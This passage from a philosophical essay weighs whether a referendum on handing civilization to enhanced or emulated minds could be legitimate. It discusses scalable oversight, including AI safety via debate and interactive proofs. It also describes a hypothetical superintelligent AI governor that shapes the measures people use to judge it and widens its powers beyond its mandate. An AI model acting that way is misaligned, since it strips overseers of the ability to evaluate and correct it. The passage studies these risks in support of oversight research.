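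Abiri suggests three substitutes for cases where nobody can explain each decision. An institution can publish stable principles that state what it will and will not do, send people short letters giving reasons in plain language, and let them have a decision reviewed. The council could adopt all three. If it had promised never to recommend a plan that forced people to become software, any citizen could catch it breaking the promise. But Abiri wants the review to be able to repair the outcome, which would be impossible after an irreversible handover.

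His sociological standard also leaves a gap, because a council could meet it by persuading everyone that it was rightful, whether or not their belief was justified. A sceptic who fears that the vote will become a formality is worried about exactly that outcome.

### Objections with a chance of success

Philip Pettit's account of domination explains what could be wrong with a benevolent council that only gives advice. Pettit counts manipulation as a form of interference, along with force and threats, but not honest persuasion. Suppose the council could write two summaries, both made up entirely of true sentences, one of which would lead 70 percent of voters to support succession and the other 70 percent to oppose it. By choosing which to publish, the council would choose the result. It is debatable whether selecting true sentences is manipulation, but the citizens would have no control over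 the council's choice, even if its members had the best of reasons.

The usual republican remedy is to give people an effective way to object. In *A militant defence of democracy* (2020), Lafont says that people bringing a legal challenge need some evidence of past success, or they may reasonably suspect that the procedure is a "farce", as it often is in authoritarian states with a democratic facade. Citizens could apply her standard to the council by checking what happened to earlier objections. If they had submitted 10,000 over the centuries and the council had changed its recommendation 300 times, they would have good evidence that it listens. If it had never changed anything, either every objection was bad or the council ignored the good ones, and citizens who cannot assess its replies could not tell which.

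### Why the checks fail together

Rost argues that this problem affects the whole theory of government, because theories of legitimacy, delegation and freedom all assume what he calls cognitive comparability, a rough likeness between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. To show what depends on this assumption, he sets out six tests and applies each to an existing institution. He then applies all six to an imagined superintelligent AI system that governs one limited area, under a constitution that lets people override it and requires them to renew its mandate regularly. A proposal that fails any one test fails overall.

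| Test | What it asks | Existing case | Verdict on the AI governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens accept the grounds for its power? | Sentencing software | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can people make it explain itself and penalize it? | Central banks | Fails for now, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
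| Non-domination | Can people contest and control what it does? | European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Parliaments' objections to EU drafts | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Can government carry on if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better institutions might help |

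In ordinary government, a weakness in one check need not spread to the others. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning and still answer to legislators. Rost thinks the checks lose this independence when the governor is far more capable than its overseers. Citizens must understand its reasons before they can accept them, evaluate its performance before they can hold it to account, and recognize an abuse before they can contest it. All three require citizens to judge the governor for themselves, so legitimacy, accountability and non-domination fail together.

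If three independent checks each miss one bad decision in ten, together they will miss only one in a thousand. But if all three fail whenever one shared ability fails, they protect people no better than a single check.

People might judge the governor by its results instead of trying to follow its reasoning. Rost replies that they would need measures of success, and that a vastly superior governor could anticipate and shape those measures. The governor might also be the only one able to tell whether the measures still reflected what people valued. He concludes that democratic authorization becomes "nominal" once people cannot effectively contest what the governor does.

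Rost considers the objection that his result is circular because his tests come from democratic and republican theory, which require understandable reasons and effective contestation, so a governor beyond human understanding could hardly have passed. He answers that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks largely pass on accountability, for instance, while sentencing software partly fails on legitimacy. He also thinks people should ask, after each failure, whether the fault lies with the governor or with the theory. In his view, the AI governor's failure shows how much the theory depends on governors and citizens having comparable minds.

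The mixed results show that the tests can distinguish between institutions. But in all of Rost's existing cases, the overseers could in principle understand those they oversee, so the cases cannot show that the tests are fair to a governor nobody can understand. Rost also defines a gap in ability as radical when overseers can no longer judge well enough to keep the checks working, so a radical gap defeats the checks by definition. People would still have to find out how large a gap has that effect, and whether the gap between the council and everyone else is that large.

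### When the superiors are fellow citizens

Some of Rost's objections are weaker when applied to the council. He writes about a single artificial governor that can issue binding decisions, but the council consists of people and only makes a recommendation. He notes, following Jürgen Habermas, that law should come out of real communication among free and equal citizens, and that an AI system stands outside that community. Enhanced reasoners at least began as members of it. Voters can also replace council members one at a time, whereas Rost sees no equivalent for an artificial governor. And enhanced reasoners who disagree can expose one another's mistakes, as might the rival AI systems he suggests for future work.

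Other problems are worse with enhanced citizens than with AI systems. A democracy could switch off an AI system during a referendum campaign without wronging anyone, if the system had no interests of its own. But enhanced citizens have the same right as anyone else to speak, organize and vote, and a government that silenced them for arguing too well would commit an obvious injustice.

Removing enhanced reasoners from office would also achieve less than removing ordinary officials, because they would be just as persuasive after leaving the council. By contrast, Cincinnatus gave up his power when he resigned as dictator of Rome, an emergency office held for six months at most. He did so in 458 BC, immediately after ending a military crisis in sixteen days.

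Citizens might also have lost much of their practice in governing long before the referendum, which would be the largest decision in history. Rost describes how a superior governor's powers can grow through a series of sensible decisions. Legislators see it do well in one area and give it another. In a crisis it acts beyond its mandate, and people approve afterwards because it succeeded. Problems overlap, so it can always show that it needs a say in a neighbouring area. Over a reflection lasting thousands of years, citizens might vote democratically to hand medicine, taxation and the courts to enhanced officials.

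### A thousand times faster

Emulated minds could dominate a debate without being any cleverer than other people. Suppose they run at 1,000 times human speed and the government holds a 30-day public consultation. For an emulated mind, the consultation would last about 82 years. If a citizen raised an objection at a hearing and the panel broke for an hour, its emulated members would have about six weeks to prepare their reply.

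The difference in thinking time would add to the effect. If a million unenhanced citizens each spent ten hours on the question, they would spend 10 million hours in total. A thousand emulated minds that worked eight hours of each day they experienced would spend 240 million. They could study every submission, draft a personal reply to its author, and test each draft on one another before sending it.

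Extending the consultation wouldn't close this gap. In a year, citizens would have twelve times as long to think, but the emulated minds would experience a thousand years. The government could require emulated minds to run at human speed whenever they worked on the referendum. That rule would be hard to enforce and would restrict people who had done nothing wrong, though democracies already limit what rich people may spend on election campaigns for a similar reason. Opponents of succession could also recruit fast minds of their own, if any were willing. The debate might then be fair, but most of it would take place between emulated minds, too fast for other citizens to follow.

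### Copies and ballots

Software minds would also strain the rule of one person, one vote. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that software is easy to copy exactly, so a population of digital minds could change as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as human populations do over centuries. In an electorate of 10 million unenhanced citizens and 10,000 emulated minds, if every emulated mind copied itself once a day, the emulated minds would be a majority after ten days, at 10.24 million. If each copy could vote, whoever could afford the most computers could decide the result of a referendum.

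The government could let all the copies of one original share a single vote. That seems reasonable for a copy made this morning, but two copies that separated on the first day of the consultation would have lived apart for about 82 subjective years by polling day. They would have half a vote each, even though they would by then be different people in most of the ways that matter, and one might support succession while the other opposed it.

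Existing democracies make new people wait to vote, usually until they are eighteen. If new copies of emulated minds also had to wait eighteen years, nobody could win a referendum by copying herself after the government called it. Emulated minds who expected a referendum could still copy themselves early, so the government might also have to limit copying. That would restrict a freedom that other citizens have when they decide how many children to raise.

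Even without election fraud, the usual reasons for giving people votes conflict when minds can be copied. Copies that reason identically add no more information than one voter, so a government that wanted only an accurate result would give them one vote in total. But the result will affect each copy's life, so anyone who values equal power has a reason to give each copy a vote. Any rule for counting copies protects unenhanced citizens only from being outnumbered, because they could keep all their votes and still vote as the fast minds persuaded them to.

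### A test for a formality

A vote is a formality if the result would have been the same however bad the proposal was, or whatever the citizens cared about. The test is therefore whether approval depends on both the merit of the proposal and the citizens' own values.

Merit is the easier part to put into numbers. Suppose that 95 percent of the handover plans the council recommends are good, and that citizens approve 90 percent of the good ones. If they also approve 90 percent of the bad ones, a "yes" vote changes nothing. An approved plan is still 95 percent likely to be good, and so is a rejected one. If citizens approve only 60 percent of the bad plans, approval raises the chance that a plan is good to about 96.6 percent:

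(0.95 × 0.90) ÷ (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.60) ≈ 0.966

The rise looks tiny because the council was already very reliable. The vote's value is easier to see if the council recommends a thousand plans, 950 of them good and 50 bad.

| Share of bad plans that citizens approve | Bad plans they stop | Good plans they stop | Chance that an approved plan is good | Chance that a rejected plan is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
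| 90% | 5 | 95 | 95% | 95% |
| 60% | 20 | 95 | 96.6% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 45 | 95 | 99.4% | 67.9% |

In the 60 percent case, citizens stop 20 bad plans and delay 95 good ones. That is worthwhile if a bad handover is more than 4.75 times as bad as a needless delay. If it is more than 28.5 times as bad, people should refuse to go ahead even after a "yes" vote, because the 30 bad plans that get through would do more harm than delaying the 855 good ones. Between those two figures, the right decision depends on how the citizens vote. When they approve good and bad plans equally often, no such range exists, and the result of the vote is never a reason to decide differently.

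If MacAskill is right that delay does very little harm, the ratio would be far above 28.5. A vote that catches four bad plans in ten would then be too weak a safeguard, even combined with a council that is right 95 percent of the time.

A society could not measure these percentages on succession itself, which happens at most once, but it could run rehearsals on smaller questions. A separate team of enhanced reasoners might plant serious flaws in half of a set of proposals, and the council would then argue for all of them without saying which were flawed. If citizens approved both halves equally often, the council's advocacy would have hidden the difference. Citizens would have to trust the team that planted the flaws, and planted flaws might be easier to notice than the council's honest mistakes.

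Values are harder to test, because a good argument can legitimately change what people want. Suppose one town prizes human self-government and another cares most about total happiness. Before the campaign, 20 percent of people in the first town and 60 percent in the second support succession. After both towns hear the same case from the council, support is 90 percent in each. People may have learned something, or the campaign may have overwhelmed a real difference between the towns. It would help to ask the converts some months later, away from the council's influence, whether the change makes sense to them given what they cared about before.

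A vote can pass one part of the test and fail the other. Citizens who followed a well-qualified panel of auditors might reject many bad plans, but Lafont would still call them politically blind if they had no idea whether the auditors shared their aims. Citizens who opposed every handover on principle would be voting on their own values, but their votes would not reflect the merits of a particular plan.

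The overall result can conceal how many voters deferred instead of judging the proposal themselves. In one of Lafont's examples, people with no opinion vote for whatever a citizens' assembly recommends, so support for the proposal comes out at 80 percent instead of 65. Opponents then seem to face much more public agreement than exists. A separate box on the ballot for "I leave this to the council" would show how many voters had deferred.

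### If the reasons matter more than the vote

If the referendum fails the test, the decision may still be legitimate, because something other than the vote might justify it. Danaher reports an argument of this kind from the philosopher Machin, who agrees with Estlund that governments owe citizens moral reasons they can understand and accept, but denies that only a democracy can supply them. In Machin's example, a government bans private schools and makes parents send their children to a nearby public school, relying on long expert reports that few parents could digest. Machin's solution uses measures other than a vote: institutions that explain the reasoning to parents, and a free press, think tanks and freedom of information laws to keep the explanation honest.

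If Machin is right, explanation alone might give citizens what the government owes them, even if a sceptic shows that the referendum adds nothing. But his solution works for school policy because journalists and think tanks can read the reports. In the council's case, nobody outside the enhanced population can check the explanation against the argument. Machin's point therefore weakens the link between legitimacy and voting without giving the council another source of legitimacy.

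Danaher expects that if policy depends on reasoning too complex for unenhanced citizens, they will either resist whatever the experts decide or defer too readily because they would rather not second-guess the experts. Resistance could make the vote as uninformative as deference would. An electorate that rejects 90 percent of good plans and 90 percent of bad ones is no better at telling them apart than one that approves 90 percent of both.

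### If the vote matters without adding information

An electorate that rejects nearly everything still has power, since it can stop the council. Defenders of the referendum can therefore say that the first half of the test measures the wrong thing. A woman who turns down a marriage proposal doesn't have to refute her suitor's reasoning, and her refusal counts even if she would have been happy with him. Citizens might have a vote for a similar reason, whether or not it helps anyone find the right answer. In *A militant defence of democracy*, Lafont herself says that people have a claim to take part because the law will coerce them, not because of what they know. Equal power may also be worth having for its own sake.

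A vote can also get people better terms. Suppose the council needs a majority, and 55 percent of citizens intend to vote against any handover that does not leave Earth under human government. They may understand nothing of the argument for succession, but the council will have to add that condition or lose. The result then depends on what the citizens want, so the vote passes the second half of the test even if it fails the first.

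This defence works only while citizens can refuse. If the council could talk that 55 percent out of their condition, it would not need to offer them anything.

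## The case for enhancing every citizen

Sceptics distrust the referendum because of the gap in ability between enhanced and unenhanced people. A society that can enhance a council could presumably narrow that gap by offering everyone the same treatment, and some would want it to do so before anybody votes on succession. They warn that if the gap remains, unenhanced citizens may lose their influence on the result, and enhanced people may come to think that the unenhanced should not have a vote at all.

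### A threshold that moves

Daniel Wikler gives a version of this warning in a chapter that the economist Robin Hanson (2009) quotes in *Future Incompetence*. Wikler starts with people who have mild intellectual disabilities. They manage well on certain farms and do not seem slow to themselves there, but they seem slow to themselves in a city, because the majority has arranged city life to suit its own abilities. The city is dangerous for them, so the state takes away some of their rights to protect them. Humane governments leave these people as much choice as is safe, but nobody supposes that they have a right to a world simple enough for them to run their own lives.

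Wikler then imagines that only some people enhance their intelligence. Adults who count as normal today could end up like the farm worker who has moved to the city. He asks whether the enhanced would be entitled to take away these adults' rights out of kindness, and answers, "In a word: yes." He also wonders whether this should make people suspicious of anyone who claims to be their guardian, or whether they object to the conclusion only because it now applies to them. Hanson uses the scenario as a test for paternalists, who should ask themselves whether they would let greatly enhanced minds run their lives.

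A society can unintentionally raise the level of competence its citizens need. *Enhancement and Civic Virtue* (Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues, 2014) cites an estimate that completing an American tax return takes an IQ of about 90, which rules out more than a fifth of adults. If enhanced officials designed a form that took an IQ of 130, about 98 percent of today's adults would be unable to complete it, even though their abilities had not changed.

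An enhanced council is too small to change how society's institutions are designed. While only one person in a hundred is enhanced, courts and tax forms still have to suit the other ninety-nine. Once eighty in a hundred are enhanced, these institutions no longer have to suit the unenhanced. Enhancing most people could therefore leave the rest worse off than enhancing hardly anyone.

Wikler's argument is about liberties, and it needs another premise to apply to votes. Governments restrict incompetent people's liberties largely to protect them from themselves, but a foolish vote hardly endangers the person who casts it, because one vote almost never decides the result. An enhanced majority that wanted to take votes away would have to argue that foolish voters endanger everyone else, as Brennan does in defending his competence principle. That would give the majority a reason to exclude incompetent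 voters, and Wikler's argument would explain how ordinary adults could become incompetent without any decline in their abilities.

Moral standards could rise in the same way. According to *Moral Enhancement and Those Left Behind*, if treatments made many people morally better, everyone else would find it harder to earn praise and avoid blame. A voter who seems careful enough today might then seem reckless.

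### Equal status and equal votes

Gentzel (2023), in *Protecting Civil Liberties in a Cognitively Enhanced Future*, argues against Wikler that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict the liberties of the incompetent for their own good, but does not let enhanced people do the same to normal adults. This holds only if competence is a fixed minimum. That is hard to accept for tasks such as filing tax returns, where people's ability to cope depends on who designed the form, but easier to accept for choices about how to live.

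Even if Gentzel is right about civil liberties, unenhanced citizens might end up free to run their own lives but without a say in humanity's future. A liberal can let a man refuse medicine for himself without letting him refuse it for everyone else, and a vote on succession is a decision for everyone.

They might instead appeal to equal moral status, the idea that each of them counts for as much as anyone else. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold, which a being meets if it can reason about what to do, hold others to account and answer for its own conduct. Everyone who meets the threshold has the same status, however well they do these things, so enhancement would make people cleverer without raising their moral status.

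In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar replies using the philosopher Thomas Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds. No improvement above a strong threshold changes moral status, while very large improvements above a weak one might, though moderate ones don't. Agar compares weak thresholds to a language school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Two intermediate students can differ a good deal in ability and still belong in the same class, but a much better student moves up. Everyone alive today falls within the ordinary human range, so their equal status is consistent with either kind of threshold and cannot show that enhanced people would be their equals.

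Agar thinks ordinary people could not describe a higher status, because they would need the abilities it depends on. He recommends that they defer to sincere enhanced beings on the matter. In the referendum, that would make the council the judge of how much its own members count. He also thinks it wrong to risk creating beings of higher status, since their needs would take precedence over everyone else's. That problem would arise mainly if some people remained unenhanced.

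The philosopher David DeGrazia tentatively favors a view without levels of moral status. Douglas (2012) explains in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* that, on this view, all sentient beings have the same status, but some are owed more because they have more or stronger interests. Douglas himself allows that some beings could have a status above personhood. In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (2013), he accepts that creating such beings might make it permissible to harm ordinary people in more situations, but argues that protection from harm need not be worse distributed overall.

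None of these views settles who should vote. On most accounts, small children matter morally as much as adults, but they have no vote. People also don't get extra votes for having more at stake. A twenty-year-old will probably live with the result of an election much longer than a ninety-year-old, but each has one vote. An enhanced person who expected to live for ten thousand years might likewise have stronger interests than her neighbours but no claim to outvote them. Equal status does defeat the argument that unenhanced people may lose their votes because they matter less. Someone could still argue that they should lose their votes because they vote badly, and enhancing them would answer that argument.

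### Reasons that everyone could follow

Danaher arrives at wide enhancement by asking what makes coercion legitimate. He begins with a narrower proposal by Laura Klaming and Anton Vedder to use magnetic brain stimulation to improve eyewitnesses' memory. They thought this would serve the common good, since everyone gains when courts convict the right people. Critics answered that constant surveillance would also help convict criminals, and that people enhanced for society's sake might come to see themselves as cogs in a machine. Danaher therefore looks for a benefit that also gives each person a stronger voice.

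Danaher bases his case for enhancing every citizen on the need for legitimate government. People in a liberal society are free by default, so anyone who coerces them owes them a justification. A way of making decisions can be justified by its good results, by its respect for people as agents who deserve reasons, or by both. He argues that enhancement would help with both.

Enhancing every citizen would improve democratic decisions by making each voter more likely to be right. By Condorcet's theorem, raising the accuracy of 1,001 independent voters from 49 to 51 percent would raise the majority's accuracy from about 26 to 74 percent.

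Danaher also expects enhanced voters to judge more independently, because they will be more confident in their own abilities. But a treatment could also lead them all to the same mistake. Suppose everyone takes the same treatment, and it has a one-in-ten chance of a hidden flaw that leads all of them to the wrong answer on succession. The majority will then be right at most 90 percent of the time, however well they otherwise reason. Suppose instead that five equal groups take five different treatments, each with its own one-in-ten chance of such a flaw, and that voters whose treatment is sound are right 90 percent of the time. In a large electorate, the majority will then be wrong only if at least three treatments are flawed, which happens less than 1 percent of the time. A government that planned to enhance everyone should therefore avoid relying on a single treatment.

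Danaher's argument about reasons goes further, because it suggests that enhancement may be necessary and not merely useful:

1. A government may coerce people only if it can give them moral reasons that they can understand and reasonably accept.
2. Some decisions depend on facts and moral arguments too complex for people of ordinary ability to understand.
3. Faced with such decisions, people either resist them, which may damage the political system, or defer too readily.
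4. Wide enhancement would help people understand the reasons for themselves.
5. Wide enhancement may therefore be necessary if complex decisions are to be legitimate.

The argument is awkward for Estlund, who rejects rule by experts because he thinks citizens are owed reasons they can accept. A democracy also fails to meet that standard if it adopts a policy for reasons citizens cannot understand.

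A society could avoid Danaher's conclusion by refusing to make decisions that its citizens cannot understand. This is often impractical in the cases he has in mind, since a court must reach a verdict even if the DNA evidence is difficult, and a government must have some policy on schools. But humanity does not have to hand over civilization. His argument gives it a reason not to do so before enhancing its citizens, but no reason to enhance them unless it wants to keep that option open.

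He expects enhancement to work like public education, raising the general level of ability without making everyone equal. That could be enough for the referendum, since citizens need only be able to follow the argument put to them, even if the council has moved on to harder ones. But the treatments he discusses may not improve their abilities that much. Better concentration and recall would help citizens follow a very long argument, but perhaps not an incomprehensible one.

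Danaher considers whether it would be enough to enhance only some of the participants in a trial. If only accuracy matters, enhancing the judge, jurors or witnesses might be enough. If the aim is to give reasons to the person the verdict binds, the defendant needs enhancing. In a referendum, the same people make the decision and have to live with it, so either aim is a reason to enhance them all. His warning against enhancing only the judges applies even more strongly to an electorate. If 60 percent of citizens accepted enhancement and voted together, they could outvote the rest on every question, including where to set the threshold of competence.

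Klaming and Vedder add that courts would have to trust the specialists who enhanced the witnesses. Citizens would likewise have to trust whoever enhanced them. If the council's own doctors did it, people would be trusting a treatment instead of an argument. That might still be an improvement, because anyone can test whether a treatment has made her better at mathematics. It would be much harder to test whether it had changed what she wanted.

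### Able citizens and good ones

People who can follow an argument may not bother to, or may follow it only to find something to use against their opponents. Jefferson and colleagues therefore ask whether enhancement could produce better citizens as well as more capable ones. They define a civic virtue as a quality someone needs to be a good citizen. Some are cognitive, such as knowing what candidates propose and being able to assess it. Others concern motives and attitudes, such as tolerance, solidarity and willingness to change one's mind when the evidence changes.

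Jefferson and colleagues think cognitive enhancement, combined with teaching, could strengthen the first kind directly and the second kind indirectly. Their evidence comes mostly from education. A review by Michael Delli Carpini found that better-informed citizens are more tolerant, more interested in politics and more likely to vote. Jefferson and colleagues acknowledge that good citizens might seek more education, or that politically active families might produce both, but they cite studies that try to allow for this and still find that education makes a difference. This is fair evidence about people within the present human range, but weak evidence about people far above it, whom nobody has been able to study.

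They also admit that people can use intelligence to defend their prejudices as well as to correct them. People tend to interpret new information to fit what they already think, so two sides can disagree more after seeing the same evidence. If a treatment enhanced supporters and opponents of succession equally, it might give both sides better arguments without bringing them closer to agreement. Jefferson and colleagues think education, such as training in science, is probably the best remedy for such biases.

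They suggest that moral enhancement might one day make people more cooperative and trusting. That could be welcome in ordinary politics, but it would be dangerous before this referendum, because a more trusting public would be more likely to accept the council's recommendation whether it was good or bad. A government that wanted an honest vote would have to keep such treatments out of the programme.

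### Citizens who refuse

Even a well-designed programme might fail to reach everyone. In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) imagines a liberal democracy where genetic enhancements are safe, effective, widely affordable and voluntary, but society still splits into enhanced and unenhanced people because many citizens distrust the government and the experts. Stories about such a split usually assume that only the rich can afford enhancement.

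The science behind enhancement is hard to understand, the state regulates the technology and large companies sell it, so distrustful people have several reasons to refuse it. Some also believe that human dignity lies in our genes, or that nature is more benign than technology. Bognar points to the many people who refused mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 after hundreds of millions of others had taken them without harm. In his story, politicians learn to exploit the distrust and whole groups come to reject enhancement. Over time they and their descendants fall behind in health, income and education until they form an underclass.

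Bognar doubts that a liberal state has a good response to people who refuse enhancement. It cannot force treatment on them. It should not call them incompetent, since someone who resists evidence is still making her own choice, and a state that denied this would soon be coercing her. Compensating them would seem to reward irrationality, and banning enhancement would impose their idea of a good life on everyone else. Bognar assumes that refusers keep equal political rights, and he adds in a note that they might even gain the advantage if politicians turned their distrust into political power.

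Before a referendum on succession, refusing the treatment could be more reasonable than it is in Bognar's story. Suppose most people who take it come out in favour of a handover. A citizen who opposes one can then sensibly predict that the treatment would probably change her vote, though she may still be wrong to avoid it. Children are a further difficulty for Bognar, who is inclined to treat the inequalities as a result of choice. Parents make some of these choices before a child is born, and the child may later have to vote on an argument she cannot follow.

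The best reply is that legitimacy depends on whether people can gain the ability to understand the arguments, not on how many do. If enhancement were open to everyone, those who declined it would be a little like citizens who never read a judge's long opinion. They could also find better advisers than they have now. For example, a community of 100,000 that distrusted the council could choose a hundred of its own members, have doctors it trusted enhance them, and ask them to read the argument on its behalf.

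But unlike enhancement, reading a legal opinion changes the reader little. Someone whose religion forbids her to alter her brain has no acceptable way to follow the council's reasons, and she may not trust the hundred when they return. An open offer of enhancement gives her a better justification than she had before, but not a complete one. She would have good grounds for insisting on keeping her vote.

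### A vote with a condition attached

The government might be tempted to give the vote only to citizens who accept enhancement. Many would then take the treatment to keep their vote, and they would probably not be acting freely.

Danaher denies that enhancement has to be coercive. Following the philosophers Robert Nozick and Alan Wertheimer, he says that one person coerces another by credibly threatening to make her worse off than she already is unless she does something she would not otherwise do. A highwayman who demands your money or your life is coercing you, but a drug company that charges a dying patient for a cure is not coercing her, because she is no worse off if she refuses. Danaher thinks enhancement is like the cure, since it gives people a way to escape a growing dependence on experts.

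Under his definition, the answer changes if the government makes the right to vote depend on treatment. Citizens already have a vote, so taking it from those who refuse would make them worse off. Giving enhanced people extra votes would have a similar effect. If half of 10 million citizens accepted treatment and received a second vote each, the other half's share of all votes would fall from 50 percent to 33 percent.

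Danaher also argues that some coercion may be justified. The state makes children go to school, partly to improve their ability to reason. It also makes adults serve on juries, and he thinks adding some enhancement to a juror's duties might not be too oppressive. But the school comparison does not support a condition on voting, because adults who learned little at school can still vote. Jurors decide other people's cases, whereas a citizen in the referendum would have to accept a change to her brain to keep a say in her own future.

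A better solution is to make the date of the referendum conditional. Since humanity can wait, the government could promise every adult a vote and hold the referendum only after everyone had been free to take a safe treatment for, say, thirty years. People who refused treatment would lose nothing they have now. The condition would have to be that treatment is available, whether or not people take it. If the law required 95 percent of citizens to accept treatment first, 6 percent could block the referendum forever, and everyone who wanted the referendum would have a reason to pressure them.

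Some pressure would remain, because employers might prefer enhanced workers and people might accept treatment to keep their jobs. The treatment might change how they voted, even though nobody would be telling them how to vote.

### An altered electorate

Suppose every citizen freely accepts enhancement, and support for succession rises from 30 to 80 percent, as it did among the volunteers enhanced by lot. The people the government first asked would have said no, and it is unclear whether the people who later said yes can speak for them.

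Electorates change as generations replace one another and as education changes individual voters, and this does not usually make a vote illegitimate. But a student can form a rough idea of what she will be like after university, whereas the results of radical enhancement may be beyond anyone's imagination. *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism* cites Bostrom's suggestion that people compare a beetle's experience with a human's, then imagine a being as far above humans as humans are above beetles. A citizen who agreed to become such a being could hardly know what kind of voter she would be.

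Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) observe in *Autonomy and Enhancement* that many otherwise different theories of autonomy give a role to reasoning ability. If those theories are right, people who reason better can be more autonomous, and an enhanced citizen's vote may be more fully her own than the vote she would have cast before enhancement. She may then be able to speak for her unenhanced self, as someone who has slept on a decision can speak for the tired person who put it off.

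This reply works for changes of mind that come from better reasoning. A drug that simply made people fond of machines could also raise support to 80 percent, but nobody would say it had made them more autonomous.

It may be hard to have the first kind of change without the second. Danaher hopes enhancement will dampen emotions that distort judgement, but he notes that people disagree about which emotions do so. For example, some think disgust distorts moral reasoning and others do not. Similarly, sorrow at the end of human self-government might be a bias, or it might be part of understanding what people would lose. A treatment that removed the sorrow would settle part of the referendum question before anyone voted.

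Gradual enhancement would help, but less than it might seem. If each of ten small steps made 5 percent of people lose touch with what they had cared about, about 40 percent would have done so by the end. People at each stage might also approve of the next one, even though those at the first stage would have been appalled by the last.

A more promising safeguard is to ask the same people before and after enhancement. Citizens could first vote on whether to begin the programme, and could rule out treatments that act on mood or attachment. Once enhanced, they would vote on succession. If the treatment wore off, they could vote again some months later, and succession would go ahead only if all three votes passed.

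By the third vote, people would no longer be able to follow the argument, though they would remember having followed it, as someone may remember once understanding a proof. They would still be deferring, but to their own earlier selves, whose motives they would know something about from experience. If support fell back to 30 percent, the result would be harder to interpret. The treatment might have given people aims they no longer shared, or they might have lost confidence in a good argument because they could no longer see how it worked.

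This safeguard works only if people can reverse the treatment. If it were permanent, humanity would have changed itself irreversibly in order to decide whether to make another irreversible change, which a long reflection is supposed to prevent. Apart from the problem of how to count copied minds, emulation would probably fail this requirement because people who had given up their bodies might be unable to return to them.

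## Whether weaker reasoners can judge stronger ones

Most positions on the referendum depend partly on whether people can recognise a bad argument from a mind much better than their own. If they can, citizens could defer to the council and still supervise it, and there would be less reason to exclude them from the vote or to enhance them first. If they can't, the vote may be a formality. No enhanced reasoners exist to test this on, so the present evidence comes from mathematics, from ordinary people who judged arguments by AI systems, and from weak AI systems that judged stronger ones. In these experiments, the stronger side usually knew more than the judge or wrote faster, but it did not use mental operations that the judge could never perform. Success would therefore not prove that citizens could judge the council, but failure would suggest that they could not.

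### Checking an answer without finding it

Nobody knows how to find the two large primes whose product is a given 600-digit number in a reasonable time with today's computers. But anyone who receives the primes can confirm the answer by multiplying them. Interactive proofs, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s, use this difference between finding an answer and checking it for claims too large to check in full. A powerful prover makes a claim, and a much weaker verifier asks questions chosen partly at random. The method works if the questions will probably expose a false claim, however cleverly the prover answers.

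Suppose a machine multiplies two tables of numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and presents the result as a third table. Repeating the work by the ordinary method would take a billion multiplications, but the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster way to check it. The verifier picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies the second table by it, and multiplies the first table by the resulting column. She then multiplies the third table by the same random column and compares the two answers. This takes about 3 million multiplications in all. If the third table contains any mistake, the answers will differ for at least half of the possible columns she could have picked. Ten tests, each with a new random column, will miss a mistake at most about once in a thousand times. The verifier can be almost certain that the result is right without knowing how the machine reached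 it.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask when a person could act as the verifier. In one example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks requirements at random, such as whether a speaker is due in two rooms at once. If the schedule has 200 requirements and breaks 20 of them, 30 random checks will find a conflict about 96 percent of the time. If it breaks only one, they will find it about 14 percent of the time. Freivalds's test does better because any single mistake shows up in half of all checks. Mathematicians have such tests for calculations and formal proofs, but not for arguments in ordinary language.

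People also make mistakes when they check claims. Zhang and colleagues point out that each extra check helps catch false claims but adds another chance of wrongly rejecting a true one. If a person carries out each check correctly 99 percent of the time and rejects a claim after one failure, a true claim may pass 100 checks only about 37 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues also describe experiments in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. These results weaken the hope that citizens could check a billion-step argument by dividing the steps among themselves.

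### Letting strong reasoners check one another

A citizen who cannot find a flaw in an argument may still recognise it when somebody points it out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei 2018) bases a method for training AI systems on this idea. (This Christiano is Paul, an AI researcher, not the philosopher Thomas.) Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The method depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

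A dispute about prime numbers illustrates how a weaker reasoner can judge stronger ones. Suppose Alice claims that there are 80,000 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge cannot count them. Bob asks Alice how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. Her two figures must add up to 80,000, so at least one is wrong, and Bob identifies a wrong one. They split that half in two and repeat the process. After about twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

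The same procedure could let citizens judge the argument that would take one reader 5,700 years to check. Suppose the council states the result it has reached halfway through its billion steps, and a dissenting member says which half contains the mistake. If they repeat this on each disputed half, after about thirty rounds they will disagree about a single step of school algebra, which a citizen can judge in a minute. For this to work, the intermediate results must be short enough to write down, and the dissenter must know at every stage which half contains the mistake.

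In theory, debate lets a judge settle much harder problems than direct checking does. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Given an argument from only one side, this judge can confirm answers that have a short proof, which covers the class of problems called NP. It can settle any problem in PSPACE if it is given a debate between perfect players. PSPACE covers everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy for human debate. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note that the original theory let the honest side use an exponential number of steps, which no real debater could carry out. They designed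 protocols in which an honest debater can win with a polynomial number of steps even if the liar uses exponentially many.

### Flaws that nobody can find

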